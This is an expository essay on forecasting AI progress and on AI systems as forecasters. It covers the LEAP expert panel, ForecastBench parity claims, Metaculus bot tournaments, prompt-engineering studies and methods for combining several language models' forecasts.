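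Forecasters kept underestimating AI progress after 2022. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, with AI experts somewhat closer. Mostly only the leaders of AI companies expected too much, and what they predicted within six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen. Todd is not a neutral judge, since he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, though he also rates his own forecasts as too slow. Company leaders have an obvious interest in sounding optimistic, but including their views would have moved the average forecast in the right direction.

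### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The XPT collected its forecasts in a single year. In 2025 the same institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys a panel every month for three years (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025; Forecasting Research Institute, *Introducing LEAP*). It collects reasons as well as numbers. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included computer scientists, economists, people from industry and staff of policy think tanks.

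Surveying the same people repeatedly shows who changed their forecasts and after what news. If different people answer each time, the median can move without anybody changing their mind. Researchers' median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever a person can, moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in one from 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether that shift reflected learning or the old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away.

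The panel's eighth wave, in 2026, was the first to repeat an earlier question, which asked how AI will affect society by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The ninth asked about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts gave AI a 0.3% chance of causing one by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. The tenth asked about benefits. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that forecasters thought rapid AI progress could add ten years to life expectancy. Most of these forecasts will take years to check.

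The Forecasting Research Institute first reported an early LEAP result as the average expert seeing a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the survey had asked a different question. It asked what share of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of progress. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of panelists to call it rapid, would answer 23%. So would an expert who sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panelist calls it rapid, and otherwise expects none to. The institute corrected the report after readers pointed out the error.

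### When would AI match superforecasters?

One question about AI progress now has enough of an answer to compare several forecasting methods. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, took up a disagreement between the statistician Nate Silver and the economist Tyler Cowen over when AI would match top human forecasters. Silver thought it would take 10 to 15 years, and Cowen thought one or two. The paper's own evidence came from ForecastBench, the institute's ongoing test of large language models (LLMs), the text-trained AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT.

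The best LLM in that test had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101 on the 0-to-1 scale, against 0.081 for superforecasters. The leading models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, a rate that would close the gap of 0.020 in about 15 months. A line fitted to the whole series projected that LLMs would match the superforecasters' score in November 2026.

In February 2026, LEAP asked its panel when AI would *beat* the superforecasters' score. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the medians as 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. (Some of the superforecasters added that it wouldn't mean much, since with enough systems entered, one would eventually get under the mark by chance.)

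According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), the institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably reached parity with skilled humans on ForecastBench, meaning that their scores were statistically indistinguishable. Wilson (2026) reported on 1 December, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, that professional forecasters were still ahead of the best bots in a separate contest, though by an insignificant margin.

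| Forecast | Event | Predicted date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | Parity | Late 2035 to late 2040 | At least nine years too late |
| Cowen | Parity | Late 2026 to late 2027 | A few months too late |
| Trend line | Parity | November 2026 (95% interval: December 2025 to January 2028) | Four months too late |
| Superforecasters' median | AI ahead | 2028 | Still open |

Someone who combined the three parity forecasts in October 2025, using the middle of Silver's and Cowen's ranges, would have got a plain average of about five years, or late 2030, because Silver's number is by far the largest. The geometric mean would have been mid-2028, and the median would have been Cowen's 18 months, or spring 2027. The median was the best of these combinations but still worse than the trend line alone. All three forecasts were too late and the trend line was the earliest, so averaging it with the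 others could only have made it worse.

The superforecasters' 2028 doesn't belong in the average, because it was a forecast of a different event and came four months later than the others. Including it would have moved the plain average to early 2030, which is closer, and the median to late 2027, which is further off.

This is only one case, and the comparison favors the trend line. The institute drew the line on its own benchmark and later used the same benchmark to declare parity, whereas Silver may have had something harder in mind than short yes/no questions. July was also the date of an announcement, not a measured date of parity. Still, extending the trend had done at least as well as the combined forecast in the XPT, and *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) points out that people who extend lines on graphs had long expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters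 in 2026 or 2027.

### What counts as an outside view?

Many people would call that trend line an outside view. They would also use the term for the opposite argument, which some teams made in the XPT, that AI enthusiasts have been wrong for decades and so deserve little trust now. The two arguments lead to very different dates, and calling both "the outside view" doesn't help anyone choose between them.

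In 2019, Kokotajlo concluded that forecasters should use the outside view far more than comes naturally. Two years later, his essay *Taboo "Outside View"* recommended dropping the phrase. He argued that Tetlock's evidence mainly supports reference classes, which means counting how often similar events happened in similar situations. He said people had since stretched the term to cover extending trends, deferring to experts, averaging several methods and distrusting conclusions that sound weird, and had treated the success of reference classes as evidence for all of these. He suggested that forecasters instead name the method they are actually using, so that it is judged on its own evidence.

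The methods vary widely on that test. Plenty of evidence supports averaging, and trend rules did well in both Tetlock's early study and the XPT. Distrust of weird conclusions has no comparable track record, and in 2022 it would have been a reason to doubt that an AI would win a gold medal.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, replied that anyone who thinks people give outside views too much weight should say so, and that banning the term is a roundabout way to settle a disagreement about method. That seems right, but the disagreement is hard to state while "outside view" covers five methods. Kokotajlo gave a better defence of the old advice in his earlier review. People often insist that the world is changing too fast for history to be a guide, and they are often wrong. The habits of good forecasters also look like general skills, because forecasters who were accurate on some political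 questions tended to be accurate on quite different ones.

Short-range political questions can show who is well calibrated and how much noise averaging removes, and the XPT suggests that averaging also reduces noise in technology forecasts. Short-range questions can't show that a useful reference class exists for AGI, or that skill at forecasting the next year extends to 2050. Kokotajlo notes that even political events seem somewhat predictable two years ahead but much less so at five or ten. Good results across many subjects can also hide a bias in one of them. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that crowd forecasts on about a million questions generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

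Short-range accuracy does not settle who is right about extinction either. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their views on long-term risk. One of the next questions to resolve, in 2030, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favor the experts, who thought it nine times as likely, but a no would barely distinguish the two groups, since experts gave it 91% and superforecasters 99%.

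## AI systems as forecasters

AI forecasters make it easier to test how much an extra view adds, because researchers can vary the views in ways they can't vary the perspectives inside a person's head. They can run one LLM many times, swap it for another, or change a single sentence in its instructions, and then score the answers to hundreds of questions.

### From a question to a probability

Most of these systems turn the question into search queries and collect recent news and data. They then generate several forecasts, either by running one LLM repeatedly or by using different LLMs, and combine them into one probability. Some then adjust that probability, for example by extremizing it or correcting for past overconfidence.

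Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs dozens of simple bots of this kind. Each one searches the internet, puts the results into a prompt of about 30 lines, generates five forecasts and submits a combination of them. The prompt asks for the outcome if nothing changes, a scenario that ends in "no" and a scenario that ends in "yes". The company Cassi AI has a more elaborate system, which the Forecasting Research Institute outlines in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The system breaks the question into sub-questions, filters search results for relevance and recency, and collects forecasts from several models. Another LLM then analyzes their reasoning and produces the final forecast. Software therefore uses the dragonfly eye in both senses, as a formula and as a skill.

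Search makes it risky to test a system on past questions. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, describe two ways the answer can leak. The search can return text written after the forecast date, and the LLM's training data may already contain the outcome. Either leak can let a system score well without forecasting. The safest tests use questions whose outcomes are not yet known.

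Early results for single models were poor. In a 2023 tournament, GPT-4 did not do significantly better than answering 50% to every question, as Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) note in *AI-Augmented Predictions*. A year later, Philipp Schoenegger, Tetlock and three co-authors took the median of twelve LLMs' forecasts, which was about as accurate as a human crowd, according to Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*.

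### Two weaker models against a stronger one

A median of twelve models could do well just because one or two of them are good. Peng and colleagues set a harder test, in which two LLMs had to match a third that was more accurate than either. They used ForecastBench forecasts made between July 2024 and June 2026, and sorted 70 LLM forecasters into 16 overlapping groups of 7 to 18, so that all the forecasters in a group had answered the same set of at least 1,000 questions. They used half of the questions for training and half for testing. In each group they set aside the model with the best test score and tried every pair of the others, 1,121 pairs in all.

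Their most successful rule was a weighted sum,

$$p=\min(1,\;w_1p_1+w_2p_2),$$

with weights that minimized the Brier score on the training questions. The weights can't be negative, but they don't have to add up to 1. With weights of 0.5 and 0.3, forecasts of 60% and 80% become 54%, whereas their plain average is 70%. The rule can therefore correct two models that both tend to say "yes" too readily.

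| Rule | Groups where some pair matched or beat the strongest model | Pairs that matched or beat the strongest model | Pairs at least as good as both members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 11 of 16 | 28.1% | 95.7% |
| Weighted log odds | 8 of 16 | 7.5% | 91.2% |
| Plain average | 8 of 16 | 6.2% | 65.7% |

The "11 of 16" result is weaker than it sounds, because a group counts if just one of its pairs succeeds, and the largest group had 136 pairs. Peng and colleagues also identified the winning pairs after seeing the test results, which a real forecaster can't do. However, they picked the strongest model the same way, which made it harder to beat. The 28.1% figure is a better guide for someone who has to choose a pair in advance, but even that may be optimistic, because the training and test questions came from the same period. A real forecaster would have to learn the weights from older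 questions.

Peng and colleagues also tested whether some of the gain came from correcting each model's bias rather than from adding a second view, and found that recalibrating individual models did not generally explain the improvement. Learned weights did particularly well on finance questions, where the strongest models had Brier scores of 0.210 to 0.247 on the 0-to-1 scale, hardly better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. On politics questions the strongest models scored 0.075 to 0.111, which left much less room for a second view to improve the forecasts.

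Adding more models made little difference. The number of groups with a successful combination rose from 11 to 12 with three models, then fell back to 11 with four and five.

### Why more models stop helping

Running one LLM several times is like asking one person for several estimates (the inner crowd), so adding a different model, which may have a different bias, should help more than running the same one again. Peng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Matthew Aitchison and co-authors, which found that the strongest models' forecasts were highly correlated and that somewhat weaker but more varied models contributed much complementary information. They also cite Igor Douven, who combined fifteen LLMs and found that disagreement between them was an important source of the gain from combining them.

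Correlated errors make combining forecasts less useful, but correlated forecasts aren't a fault in themselves, since two perfect forecasters would agree on everything. LLM developers train their models on much of the same text, so a false belief that is common in that text could mislead all of the models at once.

Competing bots may also run on the same LLM. When Metaculus surveyed bot makers after its spring 2026 tournament, the ten highest-placed respondents from outside Metaculus all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model in their final forecasts, and nine used GPT-5.4. The best open-source bot included Grok, a model from xAI, because its forecasts were less correlated with the other models'.

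### Ten good bots or 274 bots

Three times a year, Metaculus compares a team of bots with ten professional forecasters, whom it chooses for their record on the site. It ranks the bots on a separate set of questions, puts the top ten in a team, and takes the team's median on yes/no questions. For those questions the score is

$$100\times\ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{pros}}},$$

where both probabilities are for what actually happened. Zero is a tie and a negative score means that the professionals did better.

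Wilson reports that the bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. A score of −0.26 is like giving the actual outcome 49.9% when the professionals gave it 50%. The p-value for the summer score was 0.935, so two equally good teams would show a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. But a tie on one set of questions doesn't rule out a real difference. The 95% interval for spring, for example, ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which includes a fairly clear lead for the professionals.

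In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, which is equivalent to giving the actual outcome a probability of 44.3% when the professionals gave it 50%. Adding 264 bots to the team of ten made the forecast much worse. The spring results were similar: the top two bots together did better than the top bot alone, teams of up to ten did about equally well, and larger teams did worse.

This doesn't prove that size itself is harmful. Every bot added after the tenth had a worse record than the ones already in the team, so larger teams also had lower average quality. Many of the added bots were also near-copies. In spring, 65 of the bots were Metaculus's own and used the same prompt. A better test of size would compare ten bots drawn at random with all 274, and I would expect the large team to do better.

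The professionals were still ahead individually. In spring, nine of the ten beat every bot, but as a team they led by only 1.25 points. In summer, they took the top four individual places and six of the top ten. Combining forecasts apparently helped the bots more, much as averaging helped hedgehogs more than foxes. One likely reason is that the professionals could see and discuss one another's forecasts.

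### Telling a model to think like a superforecaster

If the dragonfly eye is a skill, an LLM may need only instructions to use it. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 100 ForecastBench questions. The control prompt was a plain request for a probability. A second experiment tested longer prompts and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. The table shows how much some of the prompts changed the Brier score, which runs from 0 to 1 here. A negative change is an improvement.

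| Instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Say how often the event would occur in 100 similar cases | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 |
| List pros and cons | −0.009 |
| Use several reference classes | −0.004 |
| Simulate a debate | −0.003 |
| Act as a superforecaster (long version) | −0.002 |
| Act as a superforecaster (short version) | −0.001 |
| Simulate a dialogue | +0.009 |
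| Follow a procedure with conditional odds, written by superforecasters | +0.023 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose, evaluate and select | +0.033 |

Only the last three changes were statistically significant in the main analysis, and all three made the forecasts worse. A simpler analysis also found significant gains from the two base-rate prompts and from one that told the model to step back. This fits the human results, in which comparison classes had better support than "other perspectives".

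The study can't rule out small benefits. Its standard errors were about 0.005, so it could easily have missed a true gain of 0.01, which would be half the gap between the best LLM and the superforecasters in October 2025. The models also had no search results, and a simulated debate may add little when both sides have the same information.

These models are now old, and other research by Metaculus suggests that newer, stronger models depend even less on how a prompt is worded. Giving a model more time to reason did help. Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in reasoning effort, and the bot with the higher setting did better in every pair. With GPT-5.1, the higher setting raised the average score from 4.56 to 11.32.

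Prompting an LLM to reason like a superforecaster might make it a better adviser to people. In the *AI-Augmented Predictions* experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues asked 991 people to forecast six quantities, such as the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December 2023. Some had an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo whose prompt contained Tetlock's ten commandments for forecasters, including the one about clashing causal forces. Others had a "noisy" assistant, the same model told to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model that would not give forecasts.

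The average error, in standardized units, was 0.89 for the control group, 0.68 for the group with the superforecaster assistant and 0.64 for the group with the noisy assistant. Both assisted groups were clearly more accurate than the control group, but the difference between them was not significant (p = 0.391). When the researchers asked the assistants for forecasts directly, however, the superforecaster assistant was closer to the truth on all six questions. Its forecast on the migrant question was 20% too high, while the noisy assistant's was 471% too high.

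One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, had a large effect on the result. Without it, the superforecaster group had a smaller error than the noisy group, 0.40 against 0.47 (p = 0.024). But the researchers made that comparison after seeing the data, and the noisy group had smaller errors on three of the six questions, including this one. On the Bitcoin question, the superforecaster assistant's own answer was 49% too low and the noisy assistant's was 57% too low. If people tended to guess too low, the noisy assistant's error may have partly cancelled theirs.

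It's also unclear why both groups beat the control. Both used a stronger model than the control group did, and it gave them numbers to start from. Either difference could explain the gain even if the ten commandments had no effect. The researchers also checked whether the assistants made people's forecasts too similar, which would make the group's average less accurate, but found no consistent evidence that they did.

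### ForecastBench and the parity result

ForecastBench, the source of several results above, uses dataset questions and market questions. A program writes the dataset questions from regularly updated figures such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. A typical one is whether an interest rate will be higher in a week than it is today. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and are more often about single events.

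AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. By the July announcement of parity, Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The institute tested whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate and got a p-value of 0.41. The values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. These values are too high to reject equal accuracy, but they don't prove that the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters.

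The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions for this comparison in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. It acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time, and it planned to collect new predictions in autumn 2026. For now, the best response to this problem is the Metaculus tournament, where people and bots answered the same questions within days of each other and scored nearly the same.

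The superforecasters are scored on their median forecast, while each AI system is scored individually. A group's median forecast is usually more accurate than most of its members' forecasts, so a system that equals the median is probably more accurate than the typical superforecaster. But Cassi's "single" entry already combines several models, so comparing it with the superforecasters' median means comparing two combined forecasts.

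Luck may also play a part, as some superforecasters had warned. The institute's preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions, had 17 entries above the superforecasters. Luck is unlikely to explain all 17, but they aren't all independent, because three came from one company and entries that use the same LLMs can benefit from the same luck.

The most serious objection is that on market questions, the systems can see the current market price and may be copying it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Most entries score worse than the price they see, so a program that repeated it would rank well. Tetlock and Gardner recommend checking prediction markets, but a price already combines the views of many traders, and a system that only copies it adds nothing. Measuring a system's contribution would require comparing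 its score with the price's score. Copying is a less likely explanation for the near-tie at Metaculus, which hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

Good Judgment also objects that some market questions need little judgment. One of the institute's own examples is whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which climate data can largely answer. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter, but anyone can check the example.

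Some skilled forecasters have changed their minds about AI. De Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best LLMs couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In August 2026, when AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and AI systems, he said they were close. (He works with Preseen, a company that makes one of these systems.) Alexander reports that people took the top two places in the previous Cup, which had about fifty questions, and Preseen's system came third. For short-range questions with clear answers, the best AI systems now seem about as accurate as the best human teams.

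### Questions the tests leave out

Most questions in these tests resolve within weeks or months, and someone else has already chosen and worded them. Good Judgment says its clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks, for which there may be little data.

Clients also need conditional forecasts, which give the chance of one event if another happens. A finance minister may want to know how likely a recession is if interest rates rise, but nobody can score the forecast if rates don't rise.

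ForecastBench comes close to this with its combination questions, which ask, for example, whether it will rain in both of two cities. A conditional probability follows from the answers:

$$P(B\mid A)=\frac{P(A\text{ and }B)}{P(A)}.$$

A system that gives a 40% chance of rain in city A and a 30% chance of rain in both cities implies a 75% chance of rain in city B if it rains in city A. Even an accurate conditional probability may not help a minister decide whether to raise interest rates. Central banks tend to raise rates when the economy is strong, so recessions could be less common after a rise even if higher rates make them more likely. A system could predict that pattern very well and still give bad advice.
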